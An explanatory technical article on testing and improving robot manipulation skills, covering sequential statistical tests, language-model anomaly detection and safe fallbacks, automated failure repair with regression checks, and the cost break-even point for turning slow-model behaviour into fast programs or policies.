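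An engineer who stops testing as soon as the new skill is ahead will often be wrong, because each extra look at the results is another chance for it to be ahead by luck. Sequential tests correct for this, so the engineer can stop early and still trust the result. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one that also accepts graded scores, such as how much of the task the robot completed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a sequential test on graded scores cut the number of hardware trials by about 45%. In one case, it took 18 trials to establish a difference that would have needed 80 with only pass/fail results.

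All of these formulas assume independent trials, but if somebody bumps the camera at noon, every trial that afternoon may fail for the same reason. Alternating between the two systems and spreading the trials over several days keep one such accident from determining which system looks better.

Evidence that a skill works on new objects depends on how many different objects the engineer tests. A hundred successful trials with one cup are strong evidence only about that cup. If a skill works on ten different cups, it could still fail on a quarter of all cups.

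### Noticing unfamiliar situations

The robot will eventually encounter something the tests didn't include, however careful they were. A fast policy produces commands for any image it receives, so something else has to detect when an image is unlike anything in the policy's training data.

An influential design from 2024 is AESOP, which Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) described in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. It has three parts:

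1. Before the robot starts work, the system turns descriptions of its normal experience into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, and stores them.
2. While the robot works, a quick check embeds the current scene and measures how similar it is to the stored ones. If nothing stored is similar enough, the check raises an alarm.
3. A slow language model then reasons about whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous and, if so, which recovery plan to use.

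The robot has to stay safe while it waits for the slow model's answer. In one experiment, a drone had to land on a red box and could fall back on landing on a blue box or hovering in a holding zone. Suppose the drone is descending at one metre per second and the model takes three seconds to answer. If the drone starts planning a fallback only when the answer arrives, it is already three metres lower and may be unable to reach the blue box. AESOP's controller therefore chooses only movements that keep the fallbacks possible until the answer arrives. In simulation, Sinha and colleagues compared it with a controller that planned a fallback only after the answer and with one that kept fallbacks ready but ignored the delay. They concluded that the controller has to account for the delay.

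The quick check also spotted anomalies better than a model such as GPT-4 did when asked to reason about each scene, and small embedding models worked as well as large ones. But the check detects only differences from past experience, so it may flag a new tablecloth and will miss a cracked cup that looks like all the others.

False alarms add up over a task. A check that runs once a second and wrongly fires 1% of the time would raise at least one false alarm in 45% of one-minute tasks if its errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because consecutive images look alike, but it still makes more sense to count false alarms per task than per image.

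Newer systems for robot arms apply parts of this design. In Critic in the Loop, by Qin and colleagues, a critic monitors the fast policy and calls the planner when a step is complete, something looks abnormal or progress stops. AgentChord compiles the task into a graph with a monitor and recovery branches prepared in advance, so the robot can respond to a detected problem without waiting for a new model call. Problems that nobody foresaw still need something like AESOP's slow stage or the triggered calls in X-Harness.

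A fixed arm usually has a simpler fallback than a drone because it can stop and hold still. That doesn't help if the arm is pouring water or holding a pan over a flame, so an engineer has to choose a safe state for each stage of the task.

### Repairing failures round by round

Recorded failures are also the best guide to what to fix. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboEvo²*, built a loop that uses them to improve both a set of programs and a trained policy. Each round has six steps:

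1. The current policy, a version of π0.5, attempts a batch of simulated tasks, and a check separates successes from failures.
2. For each failure, GPT-6 Astra finds where it went wrong and looks for a correction in three ways at once: with code alone, with code and one recorded demonstration as a guide, and with code that can call the policy for part of the task.
3. If several corrections work, the system keeps the one with the smoothest motion.
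4. Astra merges the corrections into a library of skills, a memory of lessons, and routing rules for when to use code and when to use the policy.
5. The policy trains on its own successes and on the corrections.
6. The new programs and the new policy replace the old ones only if they do better on matched development tasks.

The researchers then tested the result in two modes. In standalone mode, the policy works without an agent. In hybrid mode, an agent directs the policy and the code skills while the robot works, so this mode still uses the slow model. The tests used 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes and 5,000 RoboTwin episodes that were not part of the repairs.

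| Round | LIBERO-PRO, standalone | RoboTwin, standalone | LIBERO-PRO, hybrid | RoboTwin, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.0% | 46.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 32.1% | 51.4% | 46.1% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 52.3% | 64.3% | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 76.4% | 77.5% | 86.0% | 87.4% |
| 8 | 84.1% | – | 90.5% | – |

The cost of Astra's calls fell from $431 to $99 per round on LIBERO-PRO and from $719 to $324 on RoboTwin, presumably in part because fewer failures were left to repair. Three complete runs on LIBERO-PRO ended at 84.1%, 82.1% and 84.9%, so the result was consistent across runs. Further reinforcement learning in the simulator raised the standalone policy to 94.8%.

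Combining several ways of finding corrections worked best. In the first round, success was 29.4% with code repairs alone, 44.9% with code and a demonstration, 45.6% with code and the policy, and 49.1% with all three. Improving both the programs and the policy also worked better than improving only one. After three rounds, hybrid success was 46.1% when only the programs changed, 49.0% when only the policy changed, and 68.3% when both did.

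Liu and colleagues also trained the policy on the failures themselves. When a failed attempt and its correction start from the same state, the system measures how much the training loss on each has changed since the start of the round:

D = change in loss on the correction − change in loss on the failure

penalty = (D + 1)² if D is above −1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the loss on the correction has fallen by 0.4 and the loss on the failure has risen by 0.2. Then D is −0.6 and the penalty is 0.16, so training keeps pushing the two losses apart until D reaches −1. Another term keeps the policy from getting worse at the correction or moving too far from the failure, because most of the failure's motions may be fine. After one round, ordinary training on the successes gave 20.1% success. Adding the penalty raised this to 29.9%, and adding the other term as well raised it to 32.1%.

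The researchers also ran the loop on a real robot, a two-armed Unitree G1-D. Programs developed in simulation succeeded in 19 of 40 trials across four tasks. The researchers used these programs to collect 40 demonstrations and trained π0.5 on them. After failures, a person roughly restored the scene and the agent found corrections, which added 80 demonstrations. The final policy succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 32 of 40 for π0.5 trained on 200 human demonstrations. The uncertainty ranges largely overlap (71% to 93% and 65% to 90%), so the automatic data may be no better than the human data, but collecting it required no remote control. In hybrid mode, the robot succeeded in 38 of 40 trials.

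The repairs don't need the strongest model. When Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, replaced Astra, the standalone policy reached 76.0% on LIBERO-PRO. The set of basic skills may limit the repairs more than the choice of model does. It has no commands for controlling force during contact or for shifting an object within the hand, so the agent can't write repairs that need them.

### When a repair breaks an older skill

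Different tasks can rely on the same skill code or policy weights, so a change that fixes one task can break another, which programmers call a regression. Liu and colleagues accept a change to a skill only if the whole task then succeeds and tasks that succeeded earlier with the same skill still do.

Changes to a policy's weights are harder to contain, because any of them can affect every task. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

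penalty = (λ ÷ 2) × sum over weights of importance × (new weight − old weight)²

The final policy succeeded in 92.5% of attempts on the original LIBERO tasks with this penalty and 72.0% without it. On LIBERO-PRO, where the repairs took place, it scored 84.1% with the penalty and 84.3% without it. Testing only the tasks under repair would have missed the loss of 20 percentage points on the original tasks.

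A short regression test can miss small drops in a skill's success rate. If a repair makes an older skill fail in one run out of ten, ten repeat runs will all succeed 35% of the time, and 30 runs will all succeed 4% of the time. But requiring a perfect score can reject a repair that did no harm. A skill that works 95% of the time will fail at least once in 20 runs about 64% of the time, even if nobody has changed it. Running the old and new versions on the same layouts and counting the layouts where their results differ avoids both problems, as long as there are enough layouts.

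DynaHarness, another system in Qin and colleagues' survey, tests each change in paired trials and then runs broader regression checks before accepting it. It also uses its records to separate cases where the robot couldn't find the target from cases where a skill ran and failed, so that repairs go to the right component. Strict checks can also reject every revision. ETA reviews each revision, replays old runs and tests the revision on unseen ones, and it accepted none in its reported runs.

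### When consolidation pays for itself

Building a fast skill costs money once, and every success afterwards is cheaper. If C is the one-off cost, s the slow model's cost per success and f the fast skill's, then N successes cost N × s with the slow model and C + N × f with the fast skill. The two are equal when

N = C ÷ (s − f)

*RobotUse* (2026) calculates cost per success as the total cost of all episodes divided by the number of confirmed successes, so the cost of failures is included. The result depends heavily on the task. The last column below is for a program that costs almost nothing to run and $120 to write, the rough estimate for a task that needs three editing sessions.

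| Test of the slow model | Cost per attempt | Success | Cost per success | Successes to recover $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWild, Claude Opus 5.5 | $43.0 | 6.28% | $685 | fewer than 1 |
| RoboWild, same model, different harness | $57.1 | 12.13% | $471 | fewer than 1 |
| RoboARCade, GPT-6 Astra | $13.89 | 48.3% | about $29 | about 4 |
| EBench, GPT-6 Astra alone | – | 46.7% | $16.82 | about 7 |

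Qin and colleagues' RoboWild cost figures come from 239 set-ups of a Dexmate robot. They are far higher than is typical because the benchmark is so hard. The model ran at its highest reasoning effort and succeeded on only 15 set-ups with the first harness, so nearly all the money went on failures. *RoboARCade* (2026), which covers 22 tasks, reports a more typical cost.

A high s doesn't make consolidation a bargain, because C usually rises with it. If a policy needs k successful runs from the slow model and T dollars of training, then C = k × s + T, and with f close to zero

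N = k + T ÷ s

A policy that needs 50 runs must succeed at least 50 times to pay for itself, however expensive the slow model is. At RoboWild's $685 per success, those runs alone would cost about $34,000.

Programs avoid this because they can generate their own practice. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), model calls for developing a frozen program cost $7.72 per task on average. The programs succeeded in 99.14% of 700 simulated episodes, compared with 70% for an earlier method that cost $403 per task. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) uses programs to produce training recordings in simulation. Setting up a task costs about $21 in model calls. Including setup, 100 recordings cost about a dollar each, so a training set of that size would cost about as much as the program in the table.

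The value of f needs as much care as s. It should include failed attempts, any rescue calls to the slow model, later repairs, and the damage that failures do:

cost per success = (cost per attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure) ÷ success rate

Suppose the slow model costs $8 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while the fast skill costs 10 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure costs $1 of someone's time, a success costs an average of $9.00 with the slow model (s) and about $0.38 with the fast skill (f), so the skill recovers its upfront cost of $120 after 14 successes. If each failure breaks a $60 vase, s is $15.56 and f is about $15.13, so recovering the $120 takes 279 successes. If the vase were slightly more expensive, the fast skill would never pay for itself.

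The slow model's price is also falling quickly. Leet and colleagues found that the lowest cost of model calls per completed subtask fell by a factor of 6.2 between July and October 2026. Learning from earlier attempts can also lower the cost. In *CAPEX* (2026), which adapts Astra's reasoning to what happened in those attempts, the cost of a successful run at moving an object from a counter to a cabinet fell from $14.57 to $1.43. If the EBench price fell by a factor of 6.2 and C stayed the same, the $120 program would need 44 successes to pay for itself instead of 7. But much of the cost of writing a program is also model calls, so C would fall too and the break-even point would rise by less.
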